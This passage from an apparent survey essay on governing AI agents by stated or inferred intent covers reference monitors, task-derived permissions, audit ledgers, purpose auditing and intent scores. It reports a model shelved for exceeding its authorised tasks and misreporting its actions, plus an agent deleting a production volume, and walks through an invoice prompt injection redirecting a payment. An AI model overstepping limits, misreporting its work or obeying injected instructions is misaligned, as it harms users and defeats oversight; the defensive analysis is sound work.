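His result doesn't specify what counts as a step. A monitor that receives more than an agent's commands can draw more distinctions. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes monitoring whole runs, including the model's chains of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. Such a monitor can distinguish between two agents that send identical commands but write different reasoning. The mathematics doesn't settle whether that reasoning reveals their aims.

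### Judging conduct in courts and release tests

Courts have long had to deal with minds they can't inspect. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that current AI agents lack intentions in the human sense, so rules that base liability on intention might leave nobody liable. They would hold agents to objective standards such as reasonable care, and hold the people and companies that build or use them responsible for failures. Where a legal rule requires an intention, they would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They think the best reason to examine a person's actual state of mind is to protect human liberty, which a program doesn't have. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, leave more room for intention and propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an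 AI system's conduct as intentional. The parallel with security is limited because a court usually assigns responsibility after the harm, while a security monitor has to decide before it.

OpenAI judged a model by its conduct in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Testers can check for both faults without knowing why the model overstepped, by comparing its logged actions with its authorised scope and with its own account.

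OpenAI also took some account of intent. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had more problems with alignment, which the article explains as the degree to which a system acts on human intent. The reports also mention deceptive behaviour, and calling a false statement deceptive is a claim about its aim. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, and that Jain found it hard to balance persistence against staying in scope. An agent that gives up at every obstacle will rarely exceed its authority, so a test of scope alone would favour a useless agent. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months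 later.

### Whether purpose comes back in

It is hard to decide an agent's authorised scope without considering what the agent is for. Ernstberger lists the task among the inputs to his safety decision, and says of the PocketOS deletion that the path "was wrong for the task". Least privilege also depends on knowing the task, because it limits an agent to the minimum access the task needs.

One way to test whether a safety check relies on purpose is to change only the task. Suppose an agent reads 40,000 customer records on two occasions, with the same credential and at the same speed. The first time, a manager has asked for an annual review of all customers, and the second time for a summary of a single account. A checker that doesn't receive the task must treat the two runs alike, so it either blocks the annual review or lets the agent read 40,000 records to summarize one account. Giving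 the checker the task lets it distinguish the runs, but it is then comparing actions with stated intent, much as Bhatnagar proposed.

Some controls don't require judging intent, such as Railway's 48-hour hold on every deletion. The hold also delays customers who do want a volume deleted that day. Most permissions can't be set without considering the task, because the same access is necessary for one job and excessive for another.

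Purpose can still inform the rules without anyone inferring an agent's aim while it runs. A person considers what the agent is for and writes a rule that the monitor applies. Ernstberger finally redefines agent intent as the safety-relevant context that determines whether the next action should be allowed, and acknowledges that this replaces the original term. Under that definition, he and Bhatnagar disagree much less than their language suggests, since both would compare an agent's actions with a recorded task and limited credentials.

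The rule itself is hard to write. Schneider warns that a ban on sending works only if its definition of "send" covers every way a message can leave the system, including obscure ones. The PocketOS rule about git commands had a gap of this kind. The yes or no that Bhatia and Neuman value is therefore only about whether an action complied with the rule's text. Whether the text captured what its author wanted is another question about intent, but people can at least work on it before the agent starts.

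### What an intent-fidelity score concedes

Bhatia and Neuman concede more than Ernstberger does. Their score is an estimate of user intent and would help determine which actions go ahead, which is a substantial part of what advocates of governing intent ask for. But Bhatia and Neuman reject the claim that the estimate amounts to proof.

The score also does poorly on the test for a usable measure, because a decision depends on it and, by their own calibration argument, its error rate is unknown. Ernstberger's risk scores have a milder form of the same problem. Deleted databases and leaked passwords leave evidence, so a company can count many of its misses afterwards. But whether a bulk export was a miss may depend on whether someone wanted the export.

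An unreliable score does less damage if it can only block actions, and can't permit any that the rules forbid. Schneider shows that when two monitors run together, the program may take a step only if both allow it, and that forbidding extra runs never violates the kind of policy that monitors enforce. If the intent-fidelity score works as a second monitor beside the rules, even a badly wrong score can't let through a deposit over the limit. It can still block a deposit that the user wanted to pay, and they may lose the flat.

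## The case for turning stated intent into permissions

A monitor can enforce a deposit limit only after someone has written the limit down. That is manageable for an agent that does the same job every day, but a general-purpose agent gets new tasks all the time, and nobody can write a policy by hand for each one. Several researchers therefore want software to derive the limits from the task. The user states a task, and the system turns it into a short list of permitted operations. A deterministic checker (one that always gives the same answer to the same input) then refuses everything else, without having to judge the agent's intent.

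### Permission from a click

The idea is older than language-model agents. *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) proposed a better way for phones and computers to give apps access to things like the camera. Some systems asked for every permission at installation, before it was clear what the app would do with them. Others interrupted the user with a prompt, which people learn to dismiss. The paper proposed taking the permission from something the user does anyway. Apps place a camera button in their own windows, but the operating system draws the button and receives the click, so an app can't disguise the button or fake the click. Pressing it lets the app take a picture, which is all the user asked for.

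A click of this kind is a stated intent with only one meaning, because the designers decided beforehand what it would grant. Software doesn't have to interpret it. But the click doesn't prove what the user intended, since an accidental one grants the same permissions.

People instruct an agent by typing a sentence, and no designer has decided which permissions every possible sentence should grant. The system therefore needs a translator to derive limits from the sentence and a checker to apply them. The checker is the much easier part, and computer scientists can prove properties of it.

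### Proposed actions as data

McCann (2026), in *Intent-Driven Computing*, sets out such a checker in detail. The running example is an agent that handles refunds for a financial services firm. In an ordinary programming language, the agent's code could send a payment request directly. McCann's language has no command that directly affects the outside world. A program can calculate whatever it likes, but to get anything done it has to submit a description of the action it proposes, which McCann calls an intent:

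*i* = (*action*, *target*, *parameters*, *context*)

A refund might be (issue refund, order 5512, $420, request from customer 88). This is a piece of data, like a row in a spreadsheet, and nothing happens when the program creates it. A separate component, the governance interpreter, then applies the firm's policy:

*G*(*P*, *i*, *c*) = (*d*, *r*)

Here *P* is the set of policy rules, *c* is the recorded state of the system at that moment, *d* is the decision and *r* is a record of it. If the decision is "allow", the system issues the refund. If it is "deny", the system refuses the refund and tells the program so. If it is "escalate", the program waits for outside authorization, for instance because the amount exceeds what the agent may refund alone.

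The interpreter adds the record to a ledger before any refund goes out. Each entry carries a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry itself and the previous hash:

*h*ₖ = *H*(*r*ₖ, *h*ₖ₋₁)

Altering an old record changes its fingerprint and every later one, so an auditor can detect the change by recomputing the chain. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) uses a similar chain and points out that removing the most recent entries leaves a shorter but valid chain. An auditor can't detect the removal unless another party has kept a copy of the latest fingerprint.

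In a simulated run of 200 refund requests, McCann's agent proposed 847 actions. The interpreter allowed 423, denied 312 and escalated 112. Because every proposal was recorded, McCann could rerun the decisions under a different policy without running the agent again. Raising the refund limit from $500 to $1,000 would have turned 89 of the denials into approvals. Checking and recording an action took about half a millisecond, which is negligible compared with the time a typical web request takes.

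### Rice's theorem

McCann's design responds to Rice's theorem, published in 1953, which states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property. A property is semantic if it depends on what a program does rather than how its code is written. "Never refunds more than $500" is a semantic property, while "has fewer than 100 lines" is not. A semantic property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

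The proof extends the earlier argument about an agent that issues a forbidden delete command only if some other program finishes. That argument also works with other behaviour in place of the delete command, so a checker for any such property would solve the halting problem.

A single proposed refund avoids this problem because the check only has to determine whether 420 is greater than 500, not whether the program will ever exceed $500. That takes one comparison. A policy with 20 rules needs at most 20 such tests, and each one finishes, so the whole check does too. McCann concedes that it is "trivially true" that a computer can decide such questions about finite data. It is harder to ensure that every effect passes through the interpreter, and the check can't stop a payment that the program sends some other way. McCann used a proof assistant, software that checks mathematical proofs step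 by step, to verify that the language offers no other route. The proofs still assume that the operating system and hardware work correctly.

The result is a reference monitor built into a programming language. Like other reference monitors, it cannot stop a governed program from carrying out a harmful plan if the policy authorises each step, as McCann acknowledges.

McCann uses "intent" to mean a proposed action, not the aim behind it. The entry for the $420 refund could be the same whether the firm overcharged the customer or someone fooled the agent with a forged complaint. In *Security Considerations and Requirements for Intent-Based Requests in Agentic Systems*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the word to mean a statement of the outcomes someone wants, without instructions for achieving them. They call an enforceable set of limits that a system generates from such a statement a "derived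 directive". Their document is a work-in-progress draft by Huawei engineers for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet. It lists threats and requirements and defines no mechanism, but its vocabulary is helpful. McCann's interpreter checks proposed actions against existing directives, and deriving those directives from the user's request is a separate problem.

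### The narrowing rule

Any system that generates limits automatically will sometimes generate bad ones. Muruaga contains the damage by allowing the limits only to take authority away. Let *R* be the resources an agent may already use and *A* the types of action it may already take. Whoever starts the session declares a task specification beforehand, with its own resources *R*′ and action types *A*′. The model plays no part in this and can't change it later. The rule, which Muruaga states as a proposition, is:

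if *R*′ ⊆ *R* and *A*′ ⊆ *A*, then the agent's existing scope admits every action that the task specification admits

The existing scope admits every action that the specification admits, because the action's resource is in *R*′ and therefore in *R*, and its type is in *A*′ and therefore in *A*. The converse fails, because the scope may cover a thousand invoices and the specification only one. The software confirms that *R*′ is a subset of *R* and *A*′ is a subset of *A* before the session begins, so even a careless or corrupted specification cannot give the agent resources or action types beyond those it already had.

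Muruaga's own design has an exception. The system also bans certain combinations of actions, such as reading confidential files and then sending external mail, much like Schneider's rule about sending after reading. A declared task can never add a resource or a type of action, but it can lift the ban on a combination if its specification explicitly authorises both actions. That is sensible when the task is to mail a confidential report to a client, but it means the specification needs more scrutiny than "only restricts" suggests.

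### One invoice, from sentence to refusal

Suppose a company's payment agent may read any invoice, pay any account up to £10,000 and send email. A clerk types, "Pay invoice 1107 from Northgate Printing, £240, by Friday." The translator turns the sentence into limits, using the bank account that the company has on file for Northgate. But an attacker has hidden a note in the invoice saying that Northgate has changed banks and that the company now owes £2,400. The agent then opens the invoice, follows the note and proposes the payment in the last column.

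| | Company's permission | Limit for this task | Proposed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | read invoices, pay, send email | read invoice, pay | pay |
| Invoice | any | 1107 | 1107 |
| Account | any | Northgate's account on file | a new account |
| Amount | up to £10,000 | £240 | £2,400 |
| Number of payments | unlimited | one | first |
| Deadline | none | Friday | Wednesday |

The company's standing permission allows every part of this payment, but the limits for the task rule out both the account and the amount, so the checker rejects it. It would do the same whether someone had deceived the agent, the agent was faulty or its developer was malicious. If the agent then proposes £240 to the account on file, the payment goes through and uses up the allowance, so a second identical payment fails.

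The narrowing rule alone wouldn't have stopped the bad payment, because paying was a permitted action and invoice 1107 was a permitted resource. Muruaga leaves checking a call's parameters, such as the amount, to other tools.

The clerk's sentence was also unusually complete. If it had been "pay the Northgate invoice", the system would have needed to get the amount elsewhere, most obviously from the invoice, which the attacker had altered.

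### Two ways to derive the limits

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an "intent certificate" derived from the user's authenticated message and trusted details about the request. Attachments, web pages and tool outputs may influence the agent's plan, but they are not allowed to add anything to the certificate. The certificate lists the kinds of action the request justifies (such as read, create or delete), the kinds it excludes, the resources involved and the largest permitted effect. It also includes an expiry time and a confidence score. A system can generate the certificate using fixed rules, a language model or both.

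A gateway between the agent and its tools first hides every tool that the certificate doesn't justify, so an agent working on a summary never sees an export tool. The agent could still misuse a tool it can see, so the gateway also checks each call. Let *I*⁺ be the permitted kinds of action and *I*⁻ the excluded ones. A call to tool *t* passes only if

class(*t*) ⊆ *I*⁺, class(*t*) ∩ *I*⁻ = ∅, *B*ᵣ(*x*) = 1 and *B*ₑ(*e*) = 1

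where class(*t*) is what the tool does, *x* is the content of the call and *e* is a cautious estimate of its effect. *B*ᵣ tests whether the resources are within bounds, and *B*ₑ does the same for the effect. In one of Zhu and Wang's examples, a user asks for a new entry with the amount 23.50. A proposal to enter 2350 fails the test on effects. A call that passes may still have to wait as a draft until a person has reviewed it.

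Some requests need more than one certificate. If a user says "find duplicate records, show them to me, and delete the one I approve", a single certificate would let the agent delete records while it is still searching. Zhu and Wang would issue a certificate for searching first, and another for deleting once the user has picked a record.

In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) divide the agent's inputs more finely, into four sources. Their system, IntentCap, lets each source fill only certain fields of a permission. In the invoice case, the clerk's message would supply the invoice number and the payee, the company's workflow instructions would supply the procedure, and the payment tool's description would supply the format of a call. The invoice's text could supply only observed values, such as line items for the accounts, so a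 bank account hidden in it couldn't fill the payee field, however convincing it looked.

A language model drafts the permission, which Zheng and colleagues call a lease, and a deterministic checker accepts or rejects it. For a field such as the destination, the model has to identify the words in the user's message from which it copied the value. The user's message doesn't contain the attacker's account, so the checker rejects the lease before any money moves.

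The same rule catches honest mistakes. In Zheng and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to get tables from two PDFs and report the result in a named code repository. The agent mistakes a table heading for the repository's name. A list of permitted tools wouldn't help, because the agent is using a permitted tool.

Both systems let a language model write limits that a fixed program enforces. The model's mistakes can do more damage with intent certificates:

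| | Intent certificates | IntentCap |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for the limits | The user's authenticated message and trusted request details | Four sources, each limited to its own fields |
| What a language model may write | The certificate | The lease |
| The most a bad draft can grant | Whatever the company's standing policy allows | Whatever the user's structured choices allow |
| What must be trusted | The gateway, the standing policy, the separation of the user's message from other text, and the estimates of what tools do | The component that extracts the user's authority, the labelling of sources, the checker and the enforcement software |

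IntentCap sets the lower limit on the agent's authority because a trusted component first extracts the user's maximum authority from structured parts of the message, such as the files the user selected, the destinations they named and the approvals they gave. The model can only narrow that authority. IntentCap is therefore rather like the camera button, and it too has difficulty with requests that contain no structured choice. When the clerk names no amount, Zhu and Wang's certificate has nothing to compare the £2,400 with, and their rule is to refuse or ask. IntentCap would apparently accept a value from the invoice only if the user had authorised that, say by approving "the amount printed on the invoice", in which case the forged amount would pass.

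### What the tests found

Zhu and Wang tested their whole system with three openly downloadable language models, which wrote the certificates and also proposed the calls. They devised 34 tasks and ran each three times per model, for a total of 306 trials, 198 of which involved an attack or an ambiguous request. The system accepted 40 drafts that went beyond what the user had asked for but executed none of them. In 24 of the 40, the agent had inflated an amount and the certificate's limit on it was missing or too weak, which is the failure that the 23.50 example is supposed to prevent. In the other 16, the attack disguised a deletion as the creation of a record.

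The absence of unsafe executions can't be credited to the certificates alone, because they sit on top of an earlier system, OpenPort, which already holds risky changes as drafts. Zhu and Wang didn't run the language models with OpenPort alone, so nobody knows how many unsafe actions the certificates prevented. In a separate test of 176 scripted tasks, they did run OpenPort alone, and it executed nothing unsafe either. The certificates' contribution in that test was to hide dangerous tools and reject excessive drafts, which they did without error when Zhu and Wang wrote them by hand.

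The system completed none of the 108 trials with harmless tasks outright, though in 36 it produced a draft for a person to review. Most of the rest failed because the agent's call was malformed, which is a problem with the models and the interface more than with the idea of a certificate.

Zheng and colleagues replayed recorded events from four existing benchmarks through IntentCap. It wrongly accepted none of 3,746 security-sensitive events, and it covered all 3,813 harmless actions in a test of usefulness. When they treated all four sources as a single trusted one, the checker accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have denied, or 94 per cent. Keeping the sources apart evidently prevented these errors, although attacks that smuggle in instructions through documents and tools are the kind this rule is best suited to stop. A replay uses fixed events, so it reveals little about how well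 a model would draft leases for a live agent. Zheng and colleagues leave complete attacks, and attackers who adapt to the system, to future work.

Muruaga tested 609 combinations of a task and an attack, inserting the attacker's call directly after the agent's first legitimate one so that the results didn't depend on the model's behaviour. Checking calls against the declared task cut the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6 to 4.0 per cent, and that of manipulation attacks, such as planting a false calendar entry, from 90.5 to 12.1 per cent. Eighteen attacks across all categories got through, 14 of them because they used the same type of action as the task. For example, if the task involves writing something, the checker also lets the agent write a calendar entry for the attacker.

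These figures depended on careful preparation. For each of four domains, Muruaga separately configured the action types, the banned combinations and the keywords for interpreting tasks. On a different benchmark, the complete list of banned combinations stopped all 544 attempts to steal data, but with one pair missing from the list, 39.9 per cent succeeded. The share of harmless tasks that the agent completed also fell, by 8.6 percentage points with a simulated person granting approvals and by 13.9 points without one.

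### Manifests and signed mandates

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the limits into the operating system. Before an agent starts, it must submit a manifest listing the files it may read, the places it may write to, the internet domains it may contact and the steps that need a person's approval. The system then assembles a set of functions for that agent alone. If the manifest doesn't mention the network, the agent's environment contains no function for reaching it, so the agent can't even request access. The researchers, most of them at the Chinese technology company Tencent, report no tests of the design. They admit that an agent could submit a manifest for data analysis while its code tries to scan a network, and that no analysis of the code can rule this out completely. The agent would still have only the functions assembled from its manifest.

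Payments need limits that the shop and the bank can check without access to the system that produced them. Verifiable Intent, the standard from Mastercard and Google whose name Bhatia and Neuman dispute, puts these limits in a signed mandate. The user can set a maximum amount, the permitted merchants and a time window. The digital signature shows that the holder of the user's key approved those exact values and that nobody has changed them since. The shop or bank can then compare a purchase with each limit.

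A mandate can also include instructions in ordinary language, such as "a quiet hotel near the station". A signature can prove that the user approved these words, but software can't tell whether a hotel is quiet by comparing values. An agent could book a £180 room over a nightclub and still comply with every limit the software can enforce, because the price, dates and hotel chain are all within the mandate.

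Signatures become more useful when a task passes through several agents. Jiang and colleagues describe how the user's limits can be changed or lost along the way. A compromised agent in the middle might raise the budget before passing the task on, or a later agent might receive only the previous agent's reply, without the user's original conditions. Encrypting each connection doesn't prevent this tampering, because the compromised agent is a legitimate endpoint and can read and rewrite the message. Jiang and colleagues would attach the limits to the request at the earliest point where a system can verify them, carry them along unchanged and check them again where the action takes effect. They want audit records to reveal missing checks as well as broken limits, because an agent that skips a consent step may leave a log in which every recorded action looks fine.

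The user's own device is often the earliest place to check where a request came from. Usually, only software there can determine whether the user was present and agreed to the request or another app forged it. Zhu and Wang's gateway and IntentCap both depend on this check being right, because each assumes that the system can identify which words came from the user.

### From the task to the limits

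Zhu and Wang make clear that their proofs cover the checker but not the translator. They prove that a certificate can never grant more than the company's policy allows, even if a compromised model wrote it. But the agent stays within what the *user* asked for only if the certificate is at least as narrow as the request and the estimate of each tool's effects is sound. In their tests, they could check each certificate against a correct one they had written for that task, but a company using the system has no correct certificates to compare against.

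Language models also seem to be better at the easier part of the translation. On 55 test requests, Zhu and Wang's three models identified the kind of action correctly in 73 to 85 per cent of cases, but the resource limits in only 18 to 58 per cent. The model that did best on resource limits also marked 86 per cent of the high-risk requests for immediate execution, which the gateway has to override. Newer models may well do better, but small error rates compound across fields. If a translator gets each of a permission's five fields right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it gets all five right only about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵).

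Stricter checks also lose useful drafts. When Zhu and Wang rescored their trials with tighter checks on the limits, the 40 excessive drafts disappeared, but the number of useful drafts fell from 36 to 15. They designed those checks after looking at the failures, so the result may overstate how well the checks work.

One remedy is to show the user the limits before the agent starts. A clerk can check "Northgate, £240, one payment, by Friday" at a glance. But many instructions are too vague to turn into such a list, and the list for a coding task might include dozens of files and commands, which few people would read.

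Even a clear limit depends on facts that the user's sentence doesn't contain. PocketOS's agent was working on a staging task, so a translator could reasonably have allowed it to delete only staging volumes. The checker would then have needed a record of which volumes were staging volumes. The agent apparently mistook a production volume for a staging one, and if PocketOS's records had contained the same mistake, the checker would have approved the deletion.

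## The case for inferring purpose from behaviour

An agent that mistakes a production volume for a staging one can send the same request as an agent that wants to destroy production data. A checker that compares requests with a list of limits doesn't need to tell the two agents apart, but an investigator working out what went wrong does. Although the investigator can't observe the agent's aim, evidence can narrow it down. Several researchers work out what an agent with a particular aim would do, and reject that aim if the agent did something else.

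### Purpose as part of a plan

Inferring purpose from behaviour was a problem in hospitals before it was a problem with AI agents. Under HIPAA, the US law on health information, staff may use a patient's record for purposes such as treatment and billing, but an access log shows only who opened which record. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, set out to automate the auditing of such rules. Earlier methods assumed that somebody had already done the hard part of labelling each action with its purpose.

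Under one definition, an action is for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. An auditor can't watch anyone plan, so the audit uses the plans that an ideal planner would make. For example, an action passes as being for treatment only if it belongs to an optimal plan for treatment that has no redundant steps. A step is redundant if the rest of the plan would achieve just as much without it.

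A step can be unnecessary without being redundant. Suppose a physician must send a patient's record to one of two specialists to get a diagnosis. Neither referral is necessary, because the other would do. But once the physician has chosen the first specialist, removing that referral from the plan leaves no diagnosis, so the referral isn't redundant. An action can also have a purpose it never achieves, as when a sensible test happens to fail.

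To find the optimal plans, Tschantz and colleagues describe the physician's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choice under uncertainty. It lists the possible states of the situation and the actions available in each. For every action it gives a reward and the probability of each next state, which depends only on the present state and the action. Here the reward measures how well the action serves the purpose under audit, so a model for treatment and a model for profit differ only in their rewards. The best total that a planner can expect from state *s* is

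*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of [ *r*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′) ]

where *r* is the immediate reward for action *a*, *P* is the probability of moving to state *s*′, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An action is optimal if it reaches this maximum.

### The X-ray referral

In their example, a hospital physician also owns a private practice that uses a new technique to get more information from X-rays. He X-rays a patient and sends the record to his practice. He says the referral was for treatment, but it also earns him money.

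For the purpose of treatment, a diagnosis is worth 12 and nothing else has any value. The X-ray is clear enough for an immediate diagnosis 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the physician has to send it to the practice, whose test succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Tschantz and colleagues don't fix a value for *γ*, so this illustration uses 0.9.

| | Without a referral | With a referral |
|---|---|---|
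| Clear X-ray | 12 | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 |
| Unclear X-ray | 0 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 |

The optimal plan includes the referral when the X-ray is unclear, because the referral is then the only way to reach a diagnosis. When the X-ray is clear, the referral adds nothing and delays the diagnosis by one step, which lowers its value from 12 to 10.8. No optimal plan for treatment includes a referral after a clear X-ray, so a log showing one proves a violation.

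If the physician sends the record *after* making the diagnosis, sending it doesn't delay the diagnosis or lower the plan's return, so ordinary optimisation would allow it. Tschantz and colleagues therefore add a do-nothing action and reject any plan that takes extra steps for the same return.

Their audit algorithm checks for both faults. It first tests whether each logged action could lead to a total above zero, the value of stopping. The late referral fails this test. The algorithm then solves the model twice, once unchanged and once with penalties so heavy that the planner has to repeat the logged actions. If repeating them lowers the best total, as it does after a clear X-ray, they weren't part of an optimal plan.

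This approach could also catch the bulk export that Bhatnagar's comparison of sets missed. An agent summarising one customer's account gains nothing from reading the other 39,999 records, so those reads are redundant, but the same reads would contribute to an annual review of all customers. The approach doesn't require anyone to think of a limit of 50 records beforehand, but someone does have to model what each record contributes to a summary.

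### What an audit can prove

Suppose instead that the X-ray was unclear and the physician made a referral. The log fits an optimal plan for treatment, but he may have done it for the money. Tschantz and colleagues model the profit motive with a reward of 9 for each referral and nothing for a diagnosis. A physician who cares only about profit would make the same referral. The physician therefore has what they call "tenable deniability", and the auditor can't remove it by studying the same log more closely.

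An auditor can therefore sometimes prove that an action was *not* for a purpose, because no good plan for that purpose would include it, but can never prove that it was, because some other purpose might lead to the same action. If staff may use records only for treatment, the audit can prove violations but not compliance. The reverse is true if they may use records for anything except profit. Under the second rule, Tschantz and colleagues would have auditors concentrate on behaviour that fits profit and doesn't fit treatment, since the physician can say that behaviour fitting both was for treatment.

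A year of logs could probably distinguish the physician's two possible purposes, though one unclear X-ray can't. Tschantz and colleagues write that his whole strategy, including what he does with clear X-rays, is optimal for either purpose, but this seems inconsistent with their own numbers. A physician who wanted only the 9 for each referral would also refer the patients with clear X-rays. He would refer all of 100 patients, while a physician who cared only about treatment would refer about 10.

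Bayes' rule gives the strength of such evidence:

new odds = old odds × *P*(behaviour | profit) / *P*(behaviour | treatment)

Suppose that one physician in 100 refers patients for profit, so the odds that a given physician does so start at 1 to 99. Suppose also that profit-seekers refer 90 per cent of patients with clear X-rays, and that honest physicians refer 2 per cent of them by mistake. One referral after a clear X-ray multiplies the odds by 45, to about 1 to 2. If mistakes are independent, a second such referral raises them to about 20 to 1. Referrals after unclear X-rays don't change the odds, however many the auditor sees, because both kinds of physician always make them.

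A profit-seeking physician who knows about the audit can refer only the unclear cases, so that his logs look exactly like an honest physician's. An auditor with only the logs has to treat the two alike, just as Schneider's monitors do. Tschantz and colleagues conclude that this justifies blunter rules, such as requiring a second opinion or forbidding physicians to refer patients to their own practices. Banning these referrals removes the opportunity, so nobody has to judge the physician's motive.

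All this assumes that the auditor has a list of possible purposes. Without one, the problem is much worse, because any log is optimal for some reward function, such as one that assigns 1 to each logged action and 0 to everything else. An unrestricted search for purposes therefore rules out nothing. A hospital can plausibly list treatment, billing, research and profit, but it is harder to list the purposes of a stranger who hides an instruction in an email.

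### Mixed purposes and bad plans

People often act for two purposes at once. Tschantz and colleagues imagine a man from Philadelphia who has a business meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture at a conference in Washington. Driving is cheaper than flying, but he doesn't have time to drive to both cities, so he flies to both. If he had cared only about the lecture, he would have driven to Washington, so the conference could argue that his flight there wasn't for the lecture. His employer has even less reason to pay for it. One could say that each flight was for both purposes, since he would have driven if he'd had only one engagement, but then the conference would seem to owe him for the flight to New York as well. The usual model of such a planner combines the two rewards in a weighted average. It may predict the right flights, but it doesn't identify which purpose each flight served,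 and Tschantz and colleagues leave the problem open.

When one purpose leads to another, Tschantz and colleagues judge each action by the purpose behind the decision to take it. Suppose Yahoo, which promised not to contact children for marketing, renames its games site for marketing reasons and then tells all users, including children, to update their bookmarks. Tschantz and colleagues count the message as customer service because marketing played no part in the decision to send it. Agents also work in stages, so by this reasoning PocketOS's agent deleted the volume to fix a credential mismatch, whatever the staging task was for.

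The definition also assumes that people plan perfectly. An honest physician who orders a pointless test out of poor judgment fails the audit, because no optimal plan includes the test. Tschantz and colleagues accept such false alarms, which at least identify someone who could plan better. When the rule forbids a purpose, bad planning instead causes the audit to miss violations. A physician who pursues profit clumsily doesn't match any optimal plan for profit, so the audit clears him.

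Deleting the production database was a terrible way to finish a staging task, so an auditor using an accurate model would conclude that the agent didn't do it for the task. If the agent's explanation is right, it did, but it had a false belief about the volume. In a model containing the same mistake, the deletion might well be optimal. To identify the agent's aim, the auditor needs to know what the agent believed as well as what it did. The auditor's original conclusion could still be useful to PocketOS, which would have wanted the deletion stopped whatever the agent believed.

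De Masellis, Ghidini and Ranise (2015), in *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies*, also define purpose through planning, but they avoid these difficulties by having the organisation write the plan down as a workflow instead of inferring it. In their example, a job-hunting company may read a student's exam results only after it has interviewed the student and the student has consented. A monitor checks each step as it happens and whether enough authorised staff remain to finish the workflow, since an employee who interviews a student may not also search for the jobs. Nobody knows a fast general method for the staffing check once a workflow has even one rule of this kind. The purpose here is stated intent, as in Thomas and Sandhu's task-based permissions, and the monitor can't detect an employee who follows the workflow for some other reason.

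### How close an agent came to causing harm on purpose

A score can allow for imperfect planning better than a verdict of optimal or not. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose one for investigating events such as a collision between a self-driving car and a pedestrian. They look at the car's policy, which is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state, and compare it with the policies that make a collision most and least likely. For a given state, let *P*max and *P*min be the highest and lowest probabilities of a collision under any policy, and let *P*π be the probability under the car's own policy. The intention quotient is

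*ρ* = (*P*π − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min)

and the scope of agency is

*σ* = *P*max − *P*min

A quotient of 1 means that the car's policy makes the collision as likely as possible, and a quotient of 0 means as unlikely as possible. The scope of agency measures how much the choice of policy affects how likely the collision is.

Suppose the most dangerous policy hits the pedestrian with probability 0.8, the safest with probability 0.2 and the car's own policy with probability 0.6. The agency is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the quotient is (0.6 − 0.2)/0.6, or about 0.67. Now suppose the car is already skidding, and the same three probabilities are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.94. The quotient rises to 0.8, but the agency is only 0.05. The high quotient is very little evidence of intent here, because even the safest policy would almost certainly have hit the pedestrian.

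Cano Córdoba and colleagues judge a whole incident by averaging the agency over all its states. They also average the quotients, giving more weight to states with more agency. In their experiments, they count a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intentional behaviour and one of at most 0.25 as evidence of unintentional behaviour, provided that the agency is at least 0.5.

One test of the method used a simulated car that hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk, on a slippery road with a parked truck blocking the view. The quotient was 0.73, but the agency was only 0.18, so the result was inconclusive. The method then generated similar scenarios by making the road more or less slippery, making the pedestrian more or less cautious, or removing the truck. With 20 of these added, the average quotient was 0.84 and the agency was 0.50, which was enough to count as evidence that the car hit the pedestrian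 intentionally.

Varying the circumstances can evidently reveal differences between policies that don't show in a single incident. One comparison tested three driving policies that had been almost impossible to tell apart in the original incident. One policy ended with a quotient of 0.86 and another with 0.14, each after fewer than 30 scenarios. The third was at 0.53 after 100 scenarios, so its result was inconclusive.

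The score depends on which policies the investigators treat as possible. Cano Córdoba and colleagues exclude any policy that stops the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because comparing a car with one that hardly drives would be unfair. In the first example above, including a car that never moves would lower *P*min from 0.2 to 0 and raise the quotient from 0.67 to 0.75, so the same driving would count as evidence of intent.

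A high quotient also doesn't show that the collision was the aim. A car built to arrive quickly, with no regard for pedestrians, might score nearly as high as one built to hit them. Cano Córdoba and colleagues say they provide only incomplete evidence, partly because they don't know what the agent believes about the world. Their measures are better suited to questions of blame. *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis (Cano Córdoba, 2025), presents them as a way to determine responsibility after an autonomous system has caused harm. If both agency and the quotient were high, a much safer policy was available, and the manufacturer can hardly attribute the collision to bad luck.

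### Predicting behaviour from a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues turn this idea into a numerical measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

The calculation starts with a candidate goal and a set of models of how an agent pursuing it would behave, one for each possible level of success. Each model is as random as it can be while still achieving its level, so that it assumes nothing about the agent except the goal. The score is the extent to which the best of these models predicts the agent better than random guessing does. For a single choice among *n* options,

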